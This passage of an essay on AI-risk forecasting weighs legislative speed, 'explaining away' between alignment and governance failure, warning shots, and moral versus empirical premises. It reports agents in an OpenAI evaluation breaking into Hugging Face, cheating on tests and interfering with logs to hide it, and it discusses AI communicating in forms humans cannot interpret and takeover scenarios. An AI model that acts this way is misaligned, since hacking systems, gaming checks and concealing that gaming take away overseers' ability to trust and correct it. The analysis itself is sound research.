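All three states went from bill to signature in under ten months. Much of the remaining delay is time that lawmakers gave companies to prepare. A legislature that expected AGI within a year could have given them less, so that part of the delay reflects lawmakers' preferences more than limits on how fast they could act. In December 2026, someone who expects AGI at the end of 2028 has about 25 months left, which is longer than any period in the table. Someone who expects it at the end of 2027 has 13 months, which is enough for only two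 of those periods.

This sample makes governments look faster than they are, because it contains only bills that became law. Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2024 (MultiState, 2025), so California's whole effort took well over a year. After the veto he asked a group of researchers for advice, and the sponsor revised SB 53 to follow their report more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Illinois could then borrow from both California and New York, which may be why it was the fastest. Later laws may take less time than the first, at least while they have similar requirements.

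The state laws have modest requirements. They mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds annual outside audits. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan, and that a model could pass and still be risky. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards exist. Wisor and TechNet disagree about the law, but both describe a shortage of competence. Nobody has settled how an outsider should judge whether a model is safe, and an extra year would help only if someone used it to work that out.

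New York's changes look more like a lack of will. A 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the new maximum is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

### Able but unwilling?

The US federal government is the clearest case of an institution that may be well able to regulate AI but unwilling to. When Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass something similar, and blamed special interests. An OpenAI representative had told state senators that the federal government was well placed to lead because it had the resources, expertise and institutions. Both had motives for saying so, since Pritzker is a Democrat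 criticizing a Republican president and OpenAI would rather follow one set of rules than fifty.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. A single rating of "institutional competence" would average a state that wanted to regulate AI with a president who wanted to prevent it.

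On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on independent audits and internal controls, and Trump also backed a rapid build-out of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and there is no penalty for missing that date (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). If the companies comply, the first audits could begin much sooner than those in Illinois. The accord shows that a government can secure voluntary commitments within months if companies consent, but it doesn't show whether a government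 could restrain a company that refused.

Congress has been slower. During the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But members' proposals changed quickly. In June, a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals, including a revised bill from Trahan. None of them would override stronger state laws, and all three would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

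The three differ in how they would do this. Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow, including by banning fully automated AI research. The shortest timelines depend on automated research, so a government that used this power could make them wrong.

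Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, though just one Republican backs it. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that had happened on 4 December 2026, they would have begun in June 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. But the commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders halting development. So how much time the government has depends partly on how Congress writes the law.

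Forecasters can use these bills to make a concrete estimate of the chance of blocking. If someone gives a strong bill a 25% chance of becoming law in time, and the government a 40% chance of then using it to delay AGI past 2035, the chance of blocking is 10%. Someone who thinks AGI has a 70% chance of being feasible by 2035 would then forecast a 63% chance that it arrives by that date. The 40% estimate has to account for developers in other countries, since a US law wouldn't stop them.

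The record so far is good evidence that governments can pass some AI laws within two years. It also supports the pessimists' view that governments have mostly chosen mild rules, although the December bills suggest this could change. Pessimists who expect alarming failures before AGI also have to explain why those failures wouldn't lead to stricter rules. The record is weak evidence about competence, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and the other two haven't taken effect. Someone who has become more pessimistic about governments because AGI seems closer should be able to say whether their view of governments' speed, strictness or competence has changed.

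### When slow institutions also slow AI down

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan point out that institutional slowness, usually cited as a reason for pessimism, also slows AI's effects. They chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, so these critics concentrate on slowing AI itself. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

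Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think the useful next question is whether testing could become faster too, perhaps by simulating some of it on computers. Heninger's vaccine example fits this pattern, since the design took two days but the public waited most of 2020 for trials and authorization.

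They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they are building their own tests of whether AI can automate AI research. So they accept part of what people with short timelines believe without concluding that institutions are about to become irrelevant. Their position is coherent because hospitals, courts and companies may not let AI do something as soon as it can.

If the institutional slowness that makes pessimists doubt Congress also delays the adoption of AI, it gives Congress more time to act. Suppose an adequate law takes four years to write and put into effect, starting in 2026, and AI takes six years after AGI arrives to spread through the economy. If AGI arrives in 2028, harms that depend on wide adoption would come around 2034, four years after the law takes effect. If AGI arrived in 2036 instead, Congress would have sixteen years to prepare for those harms rather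 than eight, but eight would still be enough.

Other harms can happen before adoption. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without any hospital or court using them, and a system can automate research inside the company that built it without being used anywhere else. For these harms, the same change of date shortens the warning from ten years to two, and the four-year law comes too late. A fast takeoff could also shorten the six years of adoption if superintelligence can overcome the obstacles. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger reason to doubt governance of what happens inside AI companies than governance of AI in the wider economy. Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally.

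## Which AI risk beliefs should pull against each other?

Pessimism about one question is sometimes a reason for optimism about another. For example, if we hold fixed how hard AGI is to build, an earlier arrival suggests a slower takeoff. Similarly, if developers can't make AI reliable, it may attract less money and so arrive later. More generally, such tensions can arise because the same catastrophe can have several rival explanations.

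### Competing causes

Suppose alignment failure and governance failure each have a 30% chance, neither affects the other, and either is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. Someone who learns only that a catastrophe has happened should raise the probability that alignment failed from 30% to 59% (0.30 divided by 0.51). If they then learn that governance failed, that probability should fall back to 30%, because governance failure already explains the catastrophe.

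This effect is called *explaining away*. A University of Toronto lecture slide titled *Explaining away* credits the idea to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates it with a house that suddenly jumps. A truck or an earthquake could have caused the jump, so learning that there was an earthquake makes the truck less likely.

The effect disappears if a catastrophe requires both failures.

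| | Either failure is enough | Catastrophe requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 51% | 9% |
| Chance that alignment failed, given catastrophe | 59% | 100% |
| The same, once governance failure is also known | 30% | 100% |

The truth is probably somewhere in between, with one failure dangerous and two much more so. If the failures are independent beforehand, they pull against each other after a catastrophe, C, whenever

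P(C | both) × P(C | neither) < P(C | alignment failure only) × P(C | governance failure only).

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 80% if alignment and governance both fail, 20% if only one fails, and 1% if neither does. Given a catastrophe, learning that governance failed then lowers the probability of alignment failure only from 71% to 63%. If the chance of catastrophe with neither failure were 5%, learning this would not change the probability of alignment failure at all, because 80% × 5% equals 20% × 20%.

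Nobody answering a survey has seen the catastrophe, so people who consider alignment failure and governance failure separately can be pessimistic about both. But if they settle on a total first, as Heninger suspected many people do, raising one estimate forces them to lower the other. Someone who puts each failure at 30%, and thinks either is enough for catastrophe, gets a total of 51%. If they insist on that total, they must lower governance failure to 18% when they raise alignment failure to 40%, and to 2% when they raise it to 50%. The same trade occurs if catastrophe requires both failures. The total is then 9%, and keeping it there while raising alignment failure to 50% forces governance failure down to 18%. If they instead raised alignment failure to 50% because they learned something new about alignment, they should leave governance failure at 30% and let the total rise, to 65% if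 either failure is enough.

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* had 75 of the 135 researchers contacted divide their probability among five kinds of AI catastrophe and an "other" option, assuming that a catastrophe had happened. Because the six shares must add up to 100%, raising one means lowering at least one other. If the answers to each option vary equally, the average correlation between options has to be −0.2, whatever the respondents believe about AI. The survey also found that 69% had lowered their probability for a scenario called "Superintelligence" since entering the field, but its organizers warned that these researchers may have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first. A smaller share for one scenario therefore doesn't show that someone has stopped believing the argument for it.

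### Many warnings but no response

Suppose each visible AI failure has an independent 20% chance of leading governments to impose serious restrictions on AI. The chance that they have done nothing is 80% after one failure and 11% after ten. Someone who expects frequent warning shots should therefore be more hopeful about politics than someone who expects AI to look safe until it kills everyone. Anyone who expects many warnings but no response needs a reason why the warnings would all fail together. If there is a 40% chance that no warning would move governments, and the 20% figure holds otherwise, the chance of inaction after ten failures is 46%. Seeing five warnings ignored should raise that 40% to 67%.

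In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, posting as So8res, cited the response to COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that AI warning shots would help much. Governments did not coordinate to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though few people benefit from it and a pandemic had just killed millions. Soares thought a ban on dangerous AI research would be much harder, because AI has far more money behind it. In the comments, Kokotajlo replied that governments can fail at one problem and still handle a harder one, and suggested perhaps a 10% chance that they would behave sensibly about AGI. Another commenter recalled research by Anders Sandberg which found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. That would explain the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals, but it isn't encouraging about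 AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that early warnings will come from AI too weak to be the main danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could argue that a smarter AI would have seen through the request. People may also get used to such warnings, so that an AI's second escape attempt is no longer news. If so, frequent small warnings could make a strong response *less* likely.

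People disagree partly because they define warnings differently. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In the comments on Soares's post, Thomas Larsen gave a warning shot less than a 10% chance, but thought that if one happened, there was an 80% chance that civilization would put more into alignment and be more cautious in advancing capabilities. Eli Lifland gave at least one a 75% chance, and was willing to count incidents that didn't closely resemble the real danger. But he gave only a 0.66% chance that warning shots would turn a doomed future into a flourishing one, because people might have no plan ready, lack the influence to carry it out, or find that it wasn't enough. A looser definition makes warnings more common but each one less important, which removes much of the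 tension.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested some of these predictions. METR president Chris Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that before the hearing, a Republican senator had opened an investigation into OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The White House accord came the day before the hearing, though Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead,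 project optimism and police yourselves."

It is unclear how much of this response the break-in caused, but the prediction that there would be no response at all is now hard to defend. The prediction of an inadequate response is easier to defend, and the hearing suggests a better reason for it than inattention. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst both took the danger seriously but worried that China would not slow down if the United States did, though Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government so strict about the internet would let AI agents run loose. *Breaking the deadlock* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) similarly blames the failure of international AI governance on the political economy of AI, which makes coordination nearly impossible, rather than on a lack of foresight. More warnings do little to move politicians who already see the danger but are afraid to act alone.

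A severe enough warning shot could also badly damage society's ability to respond. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes an AI-assisted pandemic that overwhelms society but slows AI development much less. Governments might act even without a disaster. *Warning shots*, an essay written after the Hugging Face break-in, argues that politicians will treat AI like a possible war once they realize it threatens their own lives. A reader replied that most people change their beliefs about such things only when something visceral happens.

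### AI that can take over but can't help first

An AI able to overpower humanity would need to be very good at some combination of planning, science, hacking and persuasion. These skills are also useful in research, so it seems odd to expect AI to become that powerful without first becoming a good alignment researcher. AI companies are counting on this, since they hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next.

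In Soares's toy model, part of alignment research takes 25 consecutive years however many people work on it. A thousand AIs working at human speed wouldn't shorten that time, but AIs working 25 times as fast as people would finish that part in one year. Someone who expects AI to think much faster than humans therefore can't cite those 25 years without explaining why AI wouldn't shorten them.

Byrnes argues that if brain-like AGI goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, there may be little time in which it is useful but not yet dangerous. This removes the tension only for people who accept his theory or expect some other sudden jump.

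Takeover and alignment might also need different skills. An AI might know how to break into computers and design a pathogen, but have poor judgement about research ideas that nobody can score. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this. AI agents beat experienced researchers at fixing ten well-measured alignment failures, while Claude Fable 5 was worse than human researchers at choosing between safety proposals. But AI could develop better judgement about research before it is able to take over, since taking over and surviving without people would also require good judgement about untested plans.

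The most convincing explanation is that AI could do the research but people couldn't rely on the results. According to Painter's testimony, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. A research assistant that did this with alignment experiments could be worse than none. Reading its reasoning may not help. When Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that humans can't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He said other models could be trained to translate, but called that "a very brittle solution".

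People who distrust AI can still use its research when they can check the results. Suppose alignment needs ten years of human work, and AI does the checkable part ten times as fast but none of the rest. If 80% of the work is checkable, alignment takes 2.8 years. If only 30% is, it takes 7.3. So a person can believe that AI will soon be a brilliant researcher and still expect little help from it if they think most of the important work is hard to check. But they should also expect AI to do well on the checkable part, as it did in 2026, so they shouldn't be surprised by each new success there and then dismiss it as irrelevant.

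### One winner or many rivals

If one developer gets so far ahead during takeoff that nobody can challenge it, competition among developers can't cause a catastrophe afterwards. AI Impacts describes how competition could do so if several developers remain. The behaviour that survives best tends to spread, even if every competitor dislikes the result, and AI could intensify the competition.

Whether one developer wins depends on its lead as well as the speed of takeoff. If capability doubles every month, a three-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the same lead makes it only about 19% more capable. Suppose one developer has a 60% chance of dominating after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance after a slow one, and that destructive competition has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever several developers remain. Such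 competition would then add 27 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe if takeoff is slow, but only 12 if it is fast. Someone who becomes sure of a fast takeoff should therefore worry much less about competition among many AI developers.

They can still blame competition for the catastrophe if competition does its damage earlier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, ABC News reports. If he is right, a single company could win the race with an AI that is misaligned because the company rushed.

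Suppose a dominant developer's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if there was no race and a 40% chance if there was. The race adds 12 points to the risk if takeoff is fast (60% of 20) and two points if it is slow (10% of 20). With the earlier figures included, competition contributes 24 points if takeoff is fast and 29 if it is slow. In this example, takeoff speed changes how competition causes harm but hardly changes the total risk from it. Researchers would miss the tension if their survey asked only whether "competition between AI developers" is dangerous.

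A person who is unsure how fast takeoff will be can also take seriously both domination by one developer and catastrophic competition among several. If these outcomes exclude each other, each can have a 40% chance, but they can't each have an 80% chance.

### Can danger spread while power concentrates?

Many people worry that AI will let almost anyone carry out a devastating attack, and many worry that it will let a few people control everyone else. The two fears seem to depend on opposite assumptions about who has powerful AI. A small group will find it hard to stay on top if anyone can download a model that is nearly as good as the best, but if the group keeps the best AI to itself, terrorists can't use it.

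But an attacker may need much less capable AI than a would-be ruler does. According to Liu, Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos told senators that AI was "lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems rather than inventing new kinds of attack. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This is weak evidence about mass casualties, but it shows how AI can help an attacker without giving them lasting power.

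The speed of progress determines how far apart the two thresholds are. Suppose freely available models are always a year behind the best private ones. If AI advances at an ordinary pace, a year's lead gives its owner a modest advantage. If a year brings two centuries' worth of new technology, as in Cotra's example of fast takeoff, the owner could be overwhelmingly powerful while year-old models could already help someone make a pathogen. Fast progress therefore makes it easier to believe in both dangers at once, though it makes a lasting group of competing developers less likely.

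One danger could also cause the other. If ordinary people could build weapons of mass destruction, governments might respond by putting AI under the control of a few officials or companies. Someone could then reasonably expect dangerous AI to spread first and power to concentrate later. Without this sequence or a large gap between the thresholds, someone who raises their estimate of one danger should usually lower their estimate of the other.

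### Why did worried climate experts oppose geoengineering?

The survey that prompted Heninger's essay appears to show people combining beliefs that should pull against each other. *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019) reports a survey of climate negotiators and scientists about deliberately cooling the planet, mainly by reflecting sunlight back into space. The sample had 723 people from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). About 30% were scientists connected with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the rest with the UN climate negotiations.

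Respondents rated the likely effects of climate change by 2100 on the world and on their own country, and said how confident they were in national pledges to cut emissions. They also said whether international negotiations should include geoengineering, whether it should get more research funding, and whether they would favour using it on a large scale in an emergency. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger then estimated how each belief changed the chance that a respondent supported geoengineering, holding the other answers and several personal characteristics fixed.

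| | Include in negotiations | More research funding | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents in favour | 45% | 53% | 64% |
| Effect of expecting very bad global damage | −16 points | −19 points | −9 points |
| Effect of expecting very bad damage at home | +11 points | +25 points | +11 points |
| Effect of one more step of confidence in pledges, on a four-step scale | +8 points | +16 points | +7 points |

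People who expected severe global damage and had little faith in pledges were less supportive of geoengineering. (In the emergency column, the effect of global damage is only weakly significant and the effect of confidence in pledges isn't significant.) Dannenberg writes in *The future of geoengineering* that she and Zitzelsberger had expected the opposite. If the damage will be severe and the main remedy is failing, another remedy should look more attractive.

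Heninger guessed that the experts were answering from a general sense of doom. His guess fits the second and fourth rows of the table but not the third. Experts who expected severe damage *at home* were more supportive of research, whereas a general mood should have made both kinds of pessimism affect support in the same direction. Experts from countries that economists separately estimated would lose more from warming were also more supportive, which suggests that they were responding to their situation rather than their mood.

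The survey is also a poor test of his idea because it asked what experts wanted, not what they thought would happen. A commenter on Heninger's essay pointed out that thinking a remedy won't work is different from opposing it. Another suggested that the experts already preferred cutting emissions and saw geoengineering as a rival, so the worse they expected climate change to be, the more important it would have seemed to protect the emissions cuts. A reader objected that no single policy can solve climate change, so remedies should complement one another. The second commenter replied that they still compete, because the better geoengineering works, the less urgent emissions cuts become.

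Another survey also shows that this worry is common. SRM360's *Experts weigh in on SRM* reports a *New Scientist* poll in which 68% of 120 IPCC contributors chose reduced support for cutting emissions as one of the most serious risks of solar geoengineering. However, Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour?*, found that geoengineering specialists did not want to spend less on cutting emissions than other climate experts did, and that all the groups of experts surveyed put cutting emissions first.

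The emergency question is the best available check because respondents had to suppose that it was too late for ordinary emissions cuts to prevent a catastrophe. If experts oppose geoengineering to protect those cuts, they should have less reason to oppose it in that case. Overall support was highest on this question, and expecting severe global damage had about half as large an effect as on the other two, at nine points compared with 16 or 19. A general sense of doom would not obviously explain that difference. But the questions also differ in other ways, and the smaller effect could partly be due to chance.

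One result counts against the preferred-remedy explanation. Respondents who thought it more important to negotiate about conventional measures, such as emissions targets, were also more likely to want geoengineering on the agenda, by about 33 points for each step on the scale. Some of them may just rate everything as important. A third explanation is that people who expect severe damage think the climate is fragile and so fear the side effects of interfering with it. That would be a good reason for the two beliefs to go together. In the *New Scientist* poll, more experts picked unknown consequences (80%) and environmental consequences (74%) than reduced support for cutting emissions.

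On balance, the preferred-remedy explanation fits the survey better than a general factor of doom, though fear of side effects may fit it equally well. The commenter thought AI safety researchers did something similar, favouring technical work on alignment and so dismissing regulation. If so, pessimism about alignment and pessimism about governance should be negatively correlated, since people who rely on one remedy would think well of it and badly of the other. A general factor of doom would make the correlation positive. To test these explanations, a survey of AI researchers should ask separately whether each remedy would work and whether the respondent wants it.

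## Which parts of a position on AI risk are moral rather than empirical?

Whether to slow AI down depends on the empirical question of what would happen if we did or didn't, and on the moral question of how good or bad those outcomes would be. Most arguments about AI mix the two. One way to separate them is to ask whether two people who knew everything that will happen could still disagree about a claim. If they could, the claim contains a value judgement.

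### An argument for slowing AI and one for speeding it up

A typical argument for slowing down has six premises.

1. At the present pace, companies will probably build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. (Forecast)
2. A superintelligence that nobody has aligned would probably kill everyone. (Forecast)
3. A slowdown of many years would make this much less likely. (Forecast)
4. Extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involved, because it would also prevent all later lives. (Value judgement)
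5. A few companies have no right to expose everyone to such a risk without their consent. (Value judgement)
6. The cost of waiting is small by comparison. (Mixture)

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, holds views close to the first and third premises. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues for something close to the sixth. She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little, partly because a world that stopped AI would probably start again. That is a forecast, but how much the lost years matter is a value judgement.

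The case for speed often runs like this.

1. Without superintelligence, ageing and disease will kill most people now alive within several decades. (Forecast)
2. An aligned superintelligence would soon cure most of what kills them. (Forecast)
3. Building it now carries perhaps a 20% risk of extinction, and waiting would reduce that only slowly. (Forecast)
4. Policy should serve the people who already exist. (Value judgement)
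5. A pause could become permanent, which would be worse than taking the risk. (Mixture)

The first four premises resemble the philosopher Nick Bostrom's starting point, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he reaches the more cautious conclusion that developers should often move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The fifth premise comes from *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) by wolajacy, who expects a pause to scare off investors and end the boom. So wolajacy and Grace disagree not only about values but also about a forecast, namely whether AI development would recover from a pause.

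A single claim can be both empirical and moral. One of Amodei's reasons for not stopping, which Lifland quotes, is that "it is possible to build AI safely". This is partly a forecast of how large the risk would be and partly a moral judgment, because "safely" means with an acceptably small risk, and people can agree on the size of the risk without agreeing that it is acceptable. Lifland's reply is mostly a forecast. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China.

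Disagreements about how dangerous AI is seem to be mostly empirical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, they traced an average of 40% of the underlying disagreements to claims about cause and effect, 26% to forecasts, 19% to present facts and 11% to values. The share for values would have been 17% if people had disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some conflicts. The guests were also mostly arguing about what AI will do. Values probably matter more in arguments about policy, since no forecast implies a policy without a value premise.

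### Whose interests count?

Bostrom's simplest model counts only people who already exist, a premise he openly adopts as one moral perspective among several. He assumes that these people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The difference between these limits comes from an empirical forecast about medicine, but both depend on the moral choice to count only existing people.

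People who care about future generations can also disagree about how bad extinction would be. Someone might think a child born in 2100 will matter as much as a child alive today, yet deny that anyone loses anything by never being born. For that person, extinction is terrible mainly because of the people it kills. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, contrasts this with the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives and so counts early extinction as an enormous additional loss. Some views that put relieving suffering far above increasing happiness may not count early extinction as bad at all.

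Waiting also has victims, since about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom points out that the old and the ill have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually strengthens the case for speed. But someone who thinks people have had a full life by 70 would give more weight to the young, who have more time to wait for a safer launch. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable after 70 mainly when they are years of illness and loneliness. The two sides can disagree about whose interests should get more weight even if they accept the same mortality data.

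He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. But a patient consents to surgery, whereas most of humanity has not agreed to the launch. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Better safety research could meet the first condition without meeting the second. Whether the public agrees is an empirical question, and Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, cites a poll as evidence that it does not. Consent is also a problem for a pause, because some people would die waiting for cures without having agreed to wait.

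People also disagree about whether a world run by AI successors could be good. Greaves argues that replacing humans with AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and can feel. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett suggests that people dismiss such futures because they picture a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Forethought imagines a compromise in which today's values govern our region of space, while AIs in distant regions pursue whatever is most valuable. The disagreement depends partly on what unaligned AIs would be like, including whether they would be conscious and whether they would fill space with paperclips, but whether their happiness could make up for the loss of humanity is a moral question.

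Whether these moral judgements are true doesn't affect the probability of any event. A model is no less likely to deceive its developers if preventing a future life is no loss. But people's moral beliefs can affect events. A forecaster who learns that most voters care deeply about future generations should expect stricter laws, whether or not the voters are right.

### When the forecast contains the judgement

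Even if moral views don't affect how likely an event is, they can affect the probability a person reports for a catastrophe, because calling an outcome a catastrophe involves a value judgement. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, covers outcomes that wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A person has to decide which futures would fulfil that potential before estimating how likely we are to lose it. Greaves found that the only existing definitions that avoid such judgements are those limited to extinction, which leave out permanent dictatorship and other outcomes that worry people just as much.

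Suppose Mei and Jonas agree completely about what might happen by 2100.

| What happens by 2100 | Probability, for both | Catastrophe for Mei? | Catastrophe for Jonas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and nothing conscious replaces them | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Humans gradually die out, and AIs with rich conscious lives replace them | 10% | Yes | No |
| People live comfortably under an AI they can't overrule | 15% | Yes | No |
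| A few people use AI to rule everyone else permanently | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Humans stay in control and prosper | 60% | No | No |

Mei puts the probability of catastrophe at 40% and Jonas puts it at 15%. They would accept the same bets on every row, so the entire 25-point gap is moral.

Published estimates have the same problem. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down the figures that Christiano gave in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time at 46%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving's 50% looks close to Christiano's 46%, but the nearest of Christiano's figures in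 meaning was the 20%. (Christiano has since become more alarmed, so the two may be closer now.)

Formal definitions of catastrophe still involve a moral judgement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an AI agent's results with the value if nobody deploys an agent and with the usually much lower value of a future unrelated to human preferences. An agent's performance is catastrophic when it undoes the benefits of past human activity. This definition is useful for studying misalignment, but it measures value by what humans prefer. A civilization of happy AIs that humans didn't want would presumably score badly, so Jonas could accept the mathematics and reject the word "catastrophic".

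It helps to ask about outcomes separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats extinction, permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse as different endpoints rather than points on one scale. A survey could first ask respondents how probable each outcome is, then ask which ones they count as catastrophes.

Heninger's question about how fragile good values are also has an empirical part and a moral part. He asked whether a near miss would be nearly as good as success. The empirical part is how far an AI's aims would drift from the intended ones and what kind of world it would then build. The moral part is how good that world would be. For example, an AI might keep everyone healthy and content but never let anyone take a serious risk. One person might think this world is 90% as good as the one the AI's makers intended, and another might think it has lost nearly everything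 that made life worthwhile. The second person will call values fragile and will also report a higher probability of catastrophe. The correlation between those two answers is warranted, but it comes from a demanding idea of a good future and isn't evidence about how AI will behave.

### How much evidence is enough?

Some philosophers of science think that values also belong in empirical judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists must decide how strong it has to be before they accept or reject one, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic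 bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered this.

This applies to AI companies' risk reports. Suppose two reviewers both think a model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. One calls the risk low, while the other, who gives great weight to future generations, says the company has not shown the model to be safe. They can disagree without either having misread the evidence.

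Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but not a child, so a scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would give bad advice to either the vet or the doctor, while both could use a probability. Likewise, if evaluators report a 2% chance that a model is hiding its aims, one company can use that figure to decide whether to let the model answer customers' emails, and another to decide whether to let it run AI research.

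Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that actual science doesn't fit his view, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

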